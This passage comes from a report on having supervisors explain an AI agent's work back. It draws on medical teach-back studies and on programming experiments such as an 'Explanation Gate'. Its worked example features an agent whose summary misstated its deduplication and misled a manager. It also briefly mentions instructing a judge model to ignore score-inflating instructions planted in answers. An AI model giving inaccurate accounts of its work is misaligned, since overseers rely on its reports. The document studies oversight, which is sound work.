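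Both of them can now see that he knew the rule but had never thought about what it assumed. If this question doesn't lead him to check, the judge has to explain the problem. AHRQ advises clinicians to explain things differently the second time. The summary's wording has already failed, so repeating it more slowly probably won't help. Instead, the judge shows him two records side by side that have the same address but different names, one that the agent kept and one that it deleted.

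Then the judge asks the manager to explain again, because he could nod at the two records without seeing what they mean for the total. AHRQ tells clinicians to keep explaining and asking until patients can describe the information correctly in their own words. But a patient or manager can repeat a correction without understanding it, so the judge also asks what the agent's rule would do in a case they haven't discussed, where a customer signed up twice with two different addresses.

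The manager compares the names in all 60 cases before he answers. "It treated everyone with the same email address as one customer," he says. "For 45 records that was right, but the other 15 were different people at shared office addresses. That left their $7,500 out of the total, which should be $477,500. If someone had signed up with two addresses, it would have kept both records and counted that person twice." (The list has no such customers.) His answer passes because he gives the rule, says where it went wrong and how that changed the total, and applies it correctly to the new case.

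If the manager also had to repair the list, the judge should ask him to do it while she watches. He could explain the problem perfectly and still restore all 60 records, including the 45 duplicates, which would bring the total back to $500,000. AHRQ recommends a similar "show-me" method for actions such as using an inhaler or taking a new medicine. It says that many patients who correctly state their dose make mistakes when asked to demonstrate it.

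Some things may stay unclear even after someone passes. In this example, the manager doesn't know why the agent ignored the names, and no reason appears in its summary or log. The judge writes this down so that nobody later mistakes the pass for a complete explanation. She also keeps the first answer he gave, before she helped him. AHRQ's *Implementation Quick Start Guide* tells clinics to decide in advance where in the patient's electronic record they will document teach-back. A team could keep its notes with the agent's work, where the next person to use the list will find them.

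### Scoring the answer

Instead of only passing or failing an explanation, a judge can grade it on a finer scale to show how much understanding it shows. Several researchers use the SOLO (Structure of Observed Learning Outcomes) taxonomy, which the education researchers John Biggs and Kevin Collis devised to describe how well students connect what they know. *ToST* (2026) lists its levels, which run from missing the point to applying an idea beyond the problem at hand. The sample answers below are invented.

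| SOLO level | What the answer does | Sample answer about the customer list |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Restates the result or misses the point | "It cleaned up the list." |
| Unistructural | Names one relevant part | "It looked at the email addresses." |
| Multistructural | Names several parts without connecting them | "It compared email addresses, deleted 60 records and added up the spending." |
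| Relational | Connects the parts through causes and effects | "It treated records with the same address as one customer, so that nobody's spending would count twice. That's why the total fell from $500,000 to $470,000." |
| Extended abstract | Gives limits and applies the idea to other cases | "Matching by address fails when people share one, so we lost real customers and the total is too low. I wouldn't merge records in any list on the strength of a single detail." |

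From the second level to the third, the supervisor only adds facts. The change from the third to the fourth is larger. Karlstad University's *Learning objectives* describes students at the fourth level as able to use facts in structured reasoning and draw their own conclusions.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) adapted these levels for an Explanation Gate, which blocked AI-written code until the programmer had explained it. A language model scored each explanation from 1 to 5. Restating the code earned 1, naming one feature earned 2, and explaining how the parts work together earned 3, which was enough to pass. Partly addressing the code's limits earned 4, and fully addressing them earned 5. The scale has no multistructural level, so an explanation that named four parts correctly but didn't connect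 them had no obvious score.

That pass mark would be too low for the sales manager, who needs to know when the rule fails. The relational answer in the table gives a clear cause and effect and would probably score 3, yet someone who gave it would still send the wrong total to finance. However, *ToST* left the extended abstract level out of its evaluation, partly because students rarely reach it in short tutoring conversations. A judge who expects a supervisor to discuss limits should therefore ask a follow-up question about them before failing a relational answer.

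SOLO describes how well the parts of an answer connect, not whether the answer is true. If the manager had said that the agent compared names as well as addresses, and so could only have removed real duplicates, the explanation would have been well connected but false. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* reports that some researchers who score explanations of code use separate categories for such cases, including "relational error" for an answer that shows a high-level understanding but contains a mistake. A judge can make the same distinction by giving separate marks for structure and accuracy.

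Reciting may deserve its own category too. *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (2024) separates students who copy or recite code without showing understanding from those who misunderstand it. The distinction is useful because someone who recites the summary may know more than they have said and needs a follow-up question from the judge, while someone with a misconception needs a correction.

Researchers also define "relational" differently. In the classroom studies by Smith and colleagues, it means describing what the code is for, and in the Explanation Gate it means explaining how the parts interact. The students saw a function with an uninformative name, so they had to work out its purpose from the code. A supervisor has already read the purpose in the agent's summary, so answering "it removes duplicate customers" shows very little about whether they understood the work. The Explanation Gate's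 definition is therefore better for an explain-back.

People can apply the levels fairly consistently when the work is simple. Two researchers in Smith and colleagues' study each read 200 student answers to each of two questions and classified each answer as a line-by-line description, a description of purpose or incorrect. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.80 and 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the functions the students explained were only a few lines long. Even so, Smith and colleagues call SOLO difficult to apply, because the scorer has to judge correctness and ambiguity as well as the level. Explanations of an agent's work will usually be longer and harder to sort.

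A language model acting as the judge can give higher scores to writing in its own style, so Sankaranarayanan had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge explanations of code written by Anthropic's Claude. He also told GPT-4o to ignore any instructions inside the explanation, because a user could otherwise write that the answer deserved a 5.

### Instructions that make an agent ask

A supervisor who has no colleague available can have a coding agent ask the questions. Awesome Copilot's *Demonstrate Understanding mode instructions* (2025) set out a procedure similar to the one above. Daniel Scott-Raynsford contributed them in July 2025 to awesome-copilot, a public repository under GitHub's account. Microsoft had announced the repository six days earlier, in *Introducing the Awesome GitHub Copilot Customizations repo* (2025), as a "community-driven resource" for users of GitHub Copilot. According to the repository's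 disclaimer, third parties write the contributions and GitHub does not verify or endorse them.

Under the instructions, the agent begins with "Explain your understanding of this [feature/component/code/pattern/design] to me". It then looks for gaps and misconceptions, asking one focused question at a time. The sample questions cover most of what a supervisor needs to know, including "What would happen if we removed/changed this part?" and why the developer thinks one approach was chosen over another. If the developer still can't explain basic relationships after a long discussion, the agent should suggest background reading, help from a mentor or a simpler implementation. A simpler implementation may be the best option when nobody else on the team can explain the code either.

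The instructions don't require the user to put the summary away, so if it is in the same chat, the user can scroll up and read it. They also don't require the agent to record the first answer or anything that stayed unclear. They give the agent tools for searching the code but don't explicitly require it to check the explanation against the code. The agent should continue until it is "confident" that the user can explain the concept accurately and completely, but it has no scale for judging this. Users could fix most of these problems by adding a few lines to the instructions.

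The agent is also supposed to help users reason their way to the answer, whereas AHRQ would have a clinician explain the point again. Working out the answer may be good practice, but after enough leading questions a user could guess it. Asking about a new case would help the agent find out whether the user had guessed.

*Learning Opportunities*, a set of instructions for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, makes explaining one of several optional exercises. After a substantial change, such as new files or a different database structure, the agent offers an exercise of 10 to 15 minutes. In "Teach it back", the user explains part of the program as if to a new developer. In "Trace the path", they predict each step as the program runs. In another exercise, at the start of a session, they say what they remember from the last one. The agent has to wait for the user's answer, although it tends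 to supply one itself. It stops offering exercises for the session once the user has declined one or completed two, so it will miss people who see no need to check their understanding.

Features built into AI tools can resemble an explain-back without including one. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two such settings for Claude Code. In the Explanatory style, the agent adds short notes on its choices for the user to read. In the Learning style, it also stops at some design decisions and leaves a few lines of code for the user to write. That requires more thought than approving a summary, but the user isn't asked to explain the agent's code.

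Anthropic also says that an output style is only an instruction to the model, so nothing enforces it. For anything that has to happen every time, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. A team could use a hook to hold back a change until the supervisor passes an explain-back, but the team would still need a judge to decide whether the explanation was good enough.

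## What has medicine found by asking patients to explain back?

*Closing the loop* (Schillinger et al., 2003) reports that patients may recall or comprehend as little as half of what a doctor tells them during a visit. Most research on teach-back, in which patients restate their instructions, tests whether it helps them know more or stay healthier. A few studies also show whether a correct restatement is good evidence of understanding, which matters more to someone judging an explanation.

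### Doctors who check, and patients who do better

Schillinger and colleagues recorded visits between 38 doctors at a public hospital in San Francisco and 74 patients who had diabetes and difficulty understanding health information. They listened for moments when a doctor checked whether the patient remembered or understood something new. Doctors did this in only 12 of 61 visits and for 15 of 124 new concepts.

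The researchers looked up each patient's haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Patients whose doctors had checked their understanding were more likely to have a result at or below the group's average of 8.6%. After adjusting for other differences between patients, their odds of such a result were about 15 times as high (95% confidence interval 2 to 111). The interval is very wide because so few visits included a check, and the true difference could be modest or very large.

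UCSF's *Simple communication technique could help diabetes patients* (2003), the university's own account of the study, quotes Schillinger as looking for techniques that make doctors "more effective teachers". But the study can't show that the checking lowered anyone's blood sugar, because nobody assigned doctors at random to check or not. Doctors who check may also explain things more clearly or see their patients more often. Good blood sugar control could also lead to more checking, if patients whose diabetes is under control have calmer appointments that leave time for questions. And a blood test from around the time of the visit would mostly reflect blood sugar in the weeks before the recorded conversation.

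A software company could easily make the same mistake. If teams that use explain-backs had fewer failures, the explain-backs might be the cause, or careful teams might be more likely to use them.

Clinicians also overestimate how often they check patients' understanding. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study in which trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. A company that wants to know whether its supervisors do explain-backs should therefore look at records of the answers rather than ask the supervisors.

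### Reviews with good results and a common weakness

Since 2003, many studies have compared patients who received teach-back with patients who didn't, and several reviews have collected these studies. Dinh, Bonner and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of the teach-back method on adherence and self-management*, covered adults with chronic diseases such as heart failure, asthma and diabetes. Yen and Leasure (2019), in *Use and Effectiveness of the Teach-Back Method in Patient Education*, included adult patients in any setting. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, tried to isolate the technique's effect by excluding studies that combined it with other comprehensive strategies. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, included only randomized trials.

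| Review | Studies | Randomized trials | Clearest benefits | Weaker or mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinh and colleagues | 10 | At most 8 | Knowledge of the disease, use of inhalers | Hospital readmissions, quality of life |
| Yen and Leasure | 26 | 5 | Satisfaction, knowledge | How long the knowledge lasted |
| Talevski and colleagues | 20 | 9 | Main outcome improved in 19 studies | Few long-term results |
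| Şenol and colleagues | 9 | 9 | Accurate doses of children's medicine | Self-care, caregivers' confidence |

(The summary of Dinh and colleagues' review gives 12 studies, but the text describes 10, with 1,285 patients.)

Studies rarely tested teach-back alone, so it may not explain all of the success that Talevski and colleagues found in 19 out of 20 studies and call "overwhelming". In one trial that Dinh and colleagues describe, 79% of heart failure patients in the teach-back group were weighing themselves every day after a year, compared with 29% of the others, but the researchers had also given the teach-back group digital scales. Yen and Leasure found that all 26 studies in their review combined teach-back with other teaching, in programmes of up to 20 hours, and they warn that the other teaching may have produced the results.

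Even the studies that Talevski and colleagues counted as simple could involve a lot of teaching. In one, 25 women with breast cancer attended 8 to 11 sessions of 1.5 to 2 hours each. Afterwards they scored 62.9 on a happiness questionnaire, compared with 29.8 for the 25 women in the control group. Restating what they had learned was only one part of at least 12 hours of attention, so the difference is very little evidence about the effect of restating.

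A better comparison would give both groups the same amount of teaching. An Iranian trial came close. It randomly assigned 127 adults with type 2 diabetes and low health literacy to routine care, teaching with teach-back, or teaching with pictures. Both kinds of teaching took three weekly 20-minute sessions. Six weeks later, on a scale of how well people kept to their medication, the routine care group scored 4.32 out of 8, the picture group 6.73 and the teach-back group 7.03. Teach-back was much better than routine care, but its small lead over pictures could have been due to chance. Talevski and colleagues' review counts what is evidently the same trial as a success for teach-back, but compares only the teach-back and routine care groups.

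An American trial with 408 emergency patients who had limited health literacy, also in Talevski and colleagues' review, added teach-back to the ordinary discharge instructions and changed little else. Patients who restated their instructions better understood how to look after themselves and what follow-up care they needed. The reviews disagree about whether the improvement in understanding their medicines was statistically significant. Yen and Leasure add that these patients understood their diagnosis, tests and treatment no better than the others did. If the same happened with agents, an explain-back might help a supervisor remember that the payment step blocks duplicate charges without helping her understand why it works that way.

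Gains in knowledge may also fade quickly. Of the 20 studies Talevski and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured most outcomes immediately after the teaching. One American study, which showed educational videos to 171 people with diabetes, tested them again two weeks later. Those who also did teach-back remembered more straight after the teaching, but by the second test they remembered no more than those who had only watched the videos. This could be a problem for a supervisor who explains a change on the day she approves it and has to repair it months later.

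One weakness could instead make teach-back look less effective than it is. None of Talevski and colleagues' 20 studies checked whether staff delivered teach-back as intended. If nurses in a teach-back group often skipped it, as the trainee doctors did, the study would have underestimated how much teach-back helps when staff use it.

### Have newer studies settled it?

Newer studies have similar findings, but they don't separate the effect of teach-back from the effects of other help given with it. Şenol and colleagues' best result was for accurate medicine doses, where they judged the evidence to be of moderate certainty, but they judged none of the main results to be at low risk of bias. In one trial they reviewed, parents in an emergency department received plain-language explanations, simpler written instructions and a standard dosing syringe as well as teach-back. A syringe with clear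 markings could make doses more accurate even if the parents never explained anything. The review also cites a recent meta-analysis of randomized trials in which the effects of teach-back on knowledge varied, while confidence and some health behaviours improved.

Two 2026 reviews looked at teach-back in particular settings. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found the most consistent gains in knowledge, self-care and adherence to treatment, and less consistent results for readmissions. It calls for research to clarify what teach-back contributes on its own. *Patient Education and Counseling Teach-Back Techniques in Telehealth* covered 10 studies of care by phone, video or other remote means, where clinicians may not see that a patient looks confused. It found that teach-back was associated with better knowledge, confidence and self-management, but the studies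 tended to be small and short. Supervisors and judges often work remotely too, so it is encouraging that teach-back seems usable at a distance.

Individual studies have kept finding gains from teach-back. *The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* compared two groups of 105 patients who had had surgery for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. With teach-back, 58 patients fully mastered what the nurses had taught them and 4 failed to reach even a basic level. With routine nursing, 42 fully mastered it and 12 failed to reach a basic level. *The effectiveness of teach-back health education combined with high-quality nursing* compared patients with an irregular heartbeat who received the same high-quality nursing with or without teach-back, and reported better knowledge and adherence in the teach-back group. This is a fairer comparison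 than one in which only one group gets digital scales, but explaining and correcting also gives patients more time with the material.

### A few minutes before surgery

The effect of that extra time is easier to see in a trial of informed consent, the process in which a patient learns about an operation and agrees to it. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink and colleagues randomly assigned 575 patients at seven US veterans' hospitals to a standard computer-based consent process, either alone or with "repeat back". Patients in the repeat-back group could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key points in their own words, according to *Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014). This requirement is very similar to a rule that a supervisor can't approve an agent's work until she has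 explained it.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their operation. The repeat-back group got 71.4% right and the other group got 68.2%, a gain of 3.2 percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer on a 30-question test. The gain was larger, at 5.7 points, for patients having surgery to clear an artery in the neck. Repeat back added an average of 2.6 minutes to the consent process.

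Those minutes might explain part of the gain. Periop Leader (2010), a trade publication, summarises a further analysis in which time spent on consent had the strongest effect on comprehension, and the effect of repeat back was weaker once the researchers adjusted for time. Any extra 2.6 minutes of discussion might have helped. Or repeat back may work by revealing misunderstandings, which take time to correct, in which case adjusting for time removes part of its real benefit. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because the comparison group didn't get the same extra minutes.

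The scores also show that passing the check may guarantee little. Every patient in the repeat-back group who signed should already have passed it, yet on average these patients got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Some of the questions may have gone beyond the key points. Similarly, a supervisor who has explained the key points of an agent's work could have large gaps elsewhere in her understanding, so it would be a mistake to record that she "understands the change".

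The patients didn't notice that they had learned more. According to Prochazka and colleagues, 69% of the repeat-back group strongly agreed that the consent was easy to understand, compared with 67% of the others, a difference well within chance. The repeat-back group was just as satisfied, so having to pass the check didn't seem to annoy them. They were more likely to strongly agree that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery (80% compared with 69%). This was one of seven comparisons, so the difference may be a fluke, but it's also possible that having to restate a decision makes people pay more attention to the other options.

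### Saying the instruction and counting the pills

The most useful counter-evidence comes from a study of drug labels, not teach-back. In 2006, Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues published interviews with 395 patients at three clinics that mainly served poor people. They showed each patient five labelled pill bottles and asked how they would take the medicine. For a cough medicine labelled "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", they also tested whether patients could count out the four pills needed for one day.

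MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading* reports that 84% of patients stated the instruction correctly, but only 80% of those with adequate literacy, 63% of those with marginal literacy and 35% of those with low literacy counted out the right number of pills. Patients with low literacy read at or below the level of an American sixth grader (aged about 11 or 12).

The gap was widest for the 75 patients with low literacy. HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients* gives their results as 70.7% for stating the instruction and 34.7% for showing how many pills to take in a day. That is 53 people who could say it and 26 who could do it. Even if all 26 were among the 53, the other 27 had stated the instruction correctly and couldn't carry it out:

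27 ÷ 53 ≈ 51%

So if a nurse had accepted a correct statement as proof of understanding, she would have been wrong about at least half of the low-literacy patients she passed. Across all 395 patients, about 332 stated the instruction correctly but about 263 counted correctly, so she would have been wrong about at least a fifth of those she passed.

These patients may have understood the instruction and only had trouble with the arithmetic. Davis and colleagues accept that the counting task may have measured skill with numbers more than reading, although they consider numeracy an aspect of literacy. Either way, a patient who takes two pills a day when the label calls for four gets half the dose. In an editorial published with the study, Schillinger wrote that many patients don't comprehend prescription labels and "cannot act on their instructions". The researchers didn't observe patients at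 home, so they don't know how many would have made a mistake with their own medicine.

The study is stronger evidence against having patients repeat an instruction than against having them explain it. Patients had the bottle in front of them, and an answer counted as correct if it included every part of the label's instruction, so a patient could pass by reading "two tablets twice daily" aloud. Teach-back doesn't allow that, and a good follow-up question, such as "How many is that in a day?", would have caught many of the patients who passed without understanding.

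A supervisor could be in the same position. She may be able to say that the shop's program refuses a second identical charge within 24 hours. Suppose a customer places the same order at nine on Monday morning, at three that afternoon and at ten on Tuesday morning. The program refuses the second order. To say what happens to the third, she has to know whether the refused order restarts the 24 hours, and she could easily have overlooked that while stating the rule perfectly.

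Dinh and colleagues describe a study of 276 heart failure patients that examined whether those who could explain their care instructions back were less likely to return to hospital. Before leaving the hospital, 84.4% of the patients correctly answered at least three of four teach-back questions, such as which foods to avoid and which warning signs to call for help about. About a week later, 77.1% of those the researchers could reach did so, but more than a third of the patients missed this follow-up. Patients who answered correctly after going home were not significantly less likely to return to hospital than those who answered incorrectly.

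This doesn't prove that the answers were worthless, because only 3.3% of the patients, or about nine people, returned because of heart failure within a year, which makes a difference hard to detect. People also return to hospital for reasons unrelated to what they know. Having patients perform a task soon after the explanation, like the pill counting, is a much fairer test of whether the explanation reflected understanding.

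Clinicians can avoid the problem by using the show-me method, in which patients demonstrate a skill. Talevski and colleagues describe a study of 42 people with asthma or another chronic lung disease. After one round of demonstration and correction, 86% used their inhaler correctly, and everyone did after two. Demonstrations also suit people whose skill is hard to put into words.

### What carries over to an agent's work

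The clinical evidence is a good reason for a team to try explain-backs, but it doesn't justify expecting much from them. Asking people to restate something and correcting their mistakes usually helps at least a little, and sometimes takes only a few minutes. The drug-label study is another reason to ask people about a new case, because stating the rule is too easy.

But a clinician who asks "How will you take these?" knows the answer and can recognise a mistake immediately. Someone judging an explanation of an agent's work first has to find the answer in the files, which could take far longer than the explanation. The 2.6 minutes in the consent trial covered a check on a familiar operation, with a computer program to guide the discussion, and would be a very optimistic estimate of how long it takes to explain an agent's work back and have the explanation checked.

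The instructions in these studies were also usually short. A prescription label has one dose and one schedule, so a judge can require the patient to explain all of it correctly. An agent's work might include a new database, changes to thirty files and a dozen choices that nobody asked for. The judge can ask about only some of these, and a supervisor may explain those perfectly while knowing nothing about the rest.

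A larger difference is that clinicians normally assume the information they have given is right. A patient who restates a correct dose and takes it is safe even without knowing why the doctor chose it, but a supervisor who accurately restates a wrong summary will approve the wrong work, as the sales manager nearly did with his list of 60 "duplicates". The outcomes in the clinical reviews include knowledge, adherence, satisfaction and readmissions, but not whether patients could spot a mistake in what they had been told, which supervisors often have to do.

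## Does having to explain AI-written work help people understand it?

An experiment with novice programmers tested whether people who explain something back get better at finding faults in it, which none of the clinical studies did. Sankaranarayanan, whose Explanation Gate blocked AI-written code until the programmer had explained it, later broke each participant's program and gave them half an hour to repair it without AI. People who had worked with the gate succeeded far more often than people who had used the AI freely. This is the most direct evidence that an explain-back can improve understanding, but the gate also did other things besides requiring an explanation.

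### Building a program, then repairing it

In autumn 2025, Sankaranarayanan recruited 78 people in the United States, 53 undergraduates and 25 recent graduates of coding bootcamps. All could write simple JavaScript, but none had worked professionally with React, a set of tools for building web pages, which the task required. He randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups and gave everyone up to 90 minutes to build a web application in which students log in, browse courses, enrol and get a warning if two courses overlap.

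The first group had the official React documentation but no AI. The second used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside a code editor and could add its code to the program with one click. The third had the same AI, but whenever they tried to add at least two lines or 50 characters of its code, the gate prompted them to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled "state updates". A program's *state* is the information it currently holds, such as the list of courses a student has enrolled in.

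A second model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation. If the score was too low, it asked two or three guiding questions and kept the code blocked until the participant wrote a better answer. On average, each participant met the gate 6.6 times and needed 2.4 attempts to pass. Sankaranarayanan reports that 62% of the rejected answers merely restated the request or the names in the code. But the software recorded only the length and score of each answer, not its text, and he doesn't explain how he classified them. The 62% may therefore come from GPT-4o's scores rather than from anyone reading the answers.

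Then he switched off the AI for everyone and put the same fault into each program. When a student enrolled in a course, the program was supposed to wait for the server's reply before showing the course as added, and to undo the enrolment if the request failed. Sankaranarayanan removed the instruction to wait and the code that undid failed enrolments. On a slow connection, a course would appear on the screen, then vanish when the student refreshed the page. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it.

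| Group | Average program score | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65.2% | 88.4 min | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| AI, no gate | 92.4% | 48.2 min | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with gate | 89.1% | 64.6 min | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The program score is the share of 12 automated tests that the finished application passed. The two AI groups built about equally good programs, as the difference of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The gate added about 16 minutes, although the people who used it still finished well before those who worked by hand. The difference in repairs between the two AI groups was much larger:

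16/26 − 6/26 = 10/26 ≈ 38 percentage points

A rough 95% interval for this difference comes from the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

38.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.615 × 0.385 ÷ 26 + 0.231 × 0.769 ÷ 26) × 100 ≈ 38.5 ± 24.7

The interval therefore runs from about 14 to 63 points. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but with 26 people in each group, the true gain could be fairly modest or very large.

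The people who wrote their programs by hand did 8 points better at the repair than the gated group, which is too small a difference to mean much. The comparison is also less fair. Sankaranarayanan says that everyone in the two AI groups had a working enrolment function before he broke it, but he doesn't say this about the group that worked by hand, which had met only 42% of the requirements when time ran out. A half-finished program also gives people less code to search.

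### Was it the explaining that helped?

The gate's questions always covered state updates, and the fault Sankaranarayanan planted was in a state update. The sample answers he used to calibrate the scoring overlap with the fault even more closely. The sample that just passes describes how the program waits for the database's confirmation before updating the list of courses, and the top-scoring sample describes how it undoes a failed enrolment. He later removed both behaviours, so a participant who had given either answer had more or less described the repair in advance.

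In a survey after the session, 64% of the gated participants who had fixed the fault said the gate was the only reason they knew where to look. This supports the gate, as Sankaranarayanan argues, but it also suggests that the gate may have helped mainly by pointing people to the right part of the program.

This matters for an explain-back because the judge doesn't know what will fail later. Suppose the judge asks the head of the shop's software team about simultaneous requests. She will be well prepared if the payment step later fails because of them, but she may be no better prepared than before if it fails because of refunds. The test of the gate would have been fairer with a second fault planted in code the questions hadn't covered, perhaps the code that compares course times.

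Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, suggests distinguishing a lack of understanding from inattention by prompting people to verify the work and seeing whether they then succeed. He has not run such a test, but a version of it would suit this experiment. The people without the gate spent much of their repair time on the buttons and other visible parts of the page rather than on the code that exchanged data with the server. Sankaranarayanan could have told some of them at the start to check how the program waits for the server. If they had then repaired the fault as often as the gated group, they would have known enough all along but looked in the wrong place. If they had still failed, the gate would probably have taught the other group something.

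The extra time is another possible explanation. People spent a median of 14.2 minutes at the gate, or about two minutes each time it appeared. Screen recordings showed that people without the gate who simply gave the AI orders rarely scrolled through its code before accepting it, so the experiment mostly compared explaining code with barely reading it. One participant said the gate "forced me to read the code I just asked the AI to write." Requiring everyone to read each change for two minutes might have had much of the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this. People without the gate would have had time for it, since they finished with an average of more than 40 minutes left.

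The gate also gave people feedback. They most often passed on their second attempt, after one round of guiding questions, which could be quite specific. In one example from the paper, a participant was told that a detail was correct but that the explanation didn't connect the request to the server with the change in state. This is a small amount of tutoring, and it again concerns the part of the program that Sankaranarayanan later broke. For a team that plans to use follow-up questions anyway, it hardly matters whether the explaining or the tutoring helped. But a team that asks for one explanation and doesn't follow up can't expect the same benefit.

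Asking the AI for explanations may also help people understand its work. Of the people without the gate, the six who repaired their programs had asked the AI an average of 4.2 questions about how its code worked, compared with 0.4 for the 20 who failed. But they chose to ask, as did the two people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who questioned the assistant about its code, so they may already have been better programmers. It would be worth testing whether people who have to question an agent learn as much as people who have to answer a judge.

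Sankaranarayanan writes that the difference in repairs "isolates the Explanation Gate as the operative variable". Because he assigned people at random, he can fairly credit the gate as a whole. But he later concedes that he can't fully rule out that the delay had an effect of its own. To separate the delay from the explaining, he would need a group that spent the same time rereading. If 42% of the rereaders could repair the fault, compared with 62% of the explainers, an experiment would need about 95 people in each group, more than three times as many as he had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

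Passing the gate also didn't guarantee that someone could do the repair. Everyone in the gated group had to have their explanations accepted before they could add the AI's code to their program, yet 10 of the 26 couldn't fix it half an hour later. Some of them may have explained the code well enough to pass without understanding it. But 8 of the 26 people who had written their own code also failed, so the repair must have been hard even for people who knew their program well.

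### A misleading score, and the limits of the experiment

Sankaranarayanan also turns the results into a measure of "epistemic debt", his term for cognitive debt. He subtracts the percentage of people in a group who repaired the fault from the group's average program score:

AI, no gate: 92.4 − 23.1 = 69.3

AI with gate: 89.1 − 61.5 = 27.6

He concludes that the gate reduced the debt by 41.7 points. But he calculates the debt by subtracting a share of people from an average share of tests passed, so it's unclear what the result measures. About 38 of the 41.7 points just repeat the difference in repairs. The other 3.3 points come from the gated group's slightly worse programs, because the formula counts a lower test score as less debt.

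Some other figures in the paper are inconsistent. It lists program scores of 95% and 98% for two participants, which 12 equally weighted tests can't produce, because passing 11 gives 91.7% and passing all 12 gives 100%. The printed counts of repairs also give a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the groups differ from what chance would produce) of 12.7, not the reported 13.8. This wouldn't change the conclusion, but such errors are a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. Sankaranarayanan has published the gate, the task and the planted fault so that others can, but nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

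He names several limits. Participants knew he was observing them, which may have made the gated group more persistent. Critics could say that the repair measured debugging skill rather than understanding, although he thinks it's a fair test because the fault was in code the participants had recently produced themselves. He tested one task in one session and doesn't know how long the benefit lasts. All his participants were novices, and the gate might only burden experts, who already understand such programs well.

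Experts can have a different problem, which is that their knowledge of a system goes out of date. Ginac gives an invented example in which an engineer who designed a payment system's protection against duplicate charges approves six months of AI-generated changes, and then customers start seeing duplicates. She goes straight to her own check and finds it working correctly. But one of the changes had given every repeated attempt a new identifying key, so her check treated each one as a new payment. Explaining each change before she approved it might have kept her knowledge up to date. Ginac thinks that reviewing changes wouldn't be enough and proposes that engineers work out the important ones again for themselves, though nobody has tested either remedy.

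### Other experiments with AI-written code

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, ran the closest comparable experiment. They had 82 data structures students do four programming tasks with an AI. Eleven students received only the AI's code and an explanation. Each of the others worked with the code using one of seven techniques, such as putting scrambled lines in order or finding errors that the AI had inserted. Then all the students wrote two similar programs without AI.

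In the Explain-before-Usage technique, the tool highlighted an important part of the code and asked a short question about it. A model scored the student's answer from 0 to 5 and gave feedback. Students answered three to five questions about each piece of code. Unlike with the Explanation Gate, they didn't have to succeed, because the tool showed them the answer after the third attempt and let them continue.

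None of the seven techniques led to significantly better programs than just receiving the code, and Explain-before-Usage wasn't among the top three by score. In the highest-scoring technique, the AI asked students what the next step should do before showing them the line of code. Those students averaged 58.3%, compared with 31.5% for those who just received the code. Even this gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.058), since most groups had only ten people. Kazemitabaar and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 153 participants rather than 82 to have a good chance of finding effects of the size they saw. One student who had to explain code complained that the questions covered small parts of it and didn't help with the whole.

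In a second study, 42 students each tried three ways of working. In one, they predicted what values part of the program would store as it ran, then explained what that part was for. They later scored 64.3% on tasks without AI, compared with 57.6% after just receiving the code, but this difference wasn't significant either. Predicting and explaining took them about 21 minutes per task, compared with 8 minutes without it.

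These results are less encouraging than Sankaranarayanan's but don't contradict them. Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether students could write new code using the same ideas, whereas Sankaranarayanan tested whether people could repair the program they had explained. An explain-back is about one particular piece of work, so the repair task is closer to it. People may well learn a lot about the code they explain without becoming better programmers in general.

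How much asking people to explain the work back can help also depends on how much understanding they lose when they let an AI do it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent built better programs but did much worse on questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). They could review each of the agent's edits and read its summaries, but that wasn't enough for them to understand the code as well as the chatbot users did.

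The students then had 20 minutes to add new features, all using the chatbot this time. The agent's users did at least as well as the others, but only because they had started from better programs. When Balepur and colleagues took this into account, the agent's users did worse. A performance test like this partly measures how good the program already was. That is one more reason not to read much into the comparison between Sankaranarayanan's gated group and the group that worked by hand. His two AI groups had programs of similar quality, so this objection applies much less to the difference between them.

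The loss of understanding can also be small. When Oertel and colleagues planted errors in short programs, people found 11% more of them in code they had written themselves than in code they had produced with a language model, and finished 20% faster. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, by contrast, three times as many people could repair a program they had written by hand as one they had built with unrestricted AI. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment wrote only a single function for each task, which anyone could reread in a few minutes. People lose little understanding of work that small, so having them explain it back can't restore much.

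### Explaining as a way of learning

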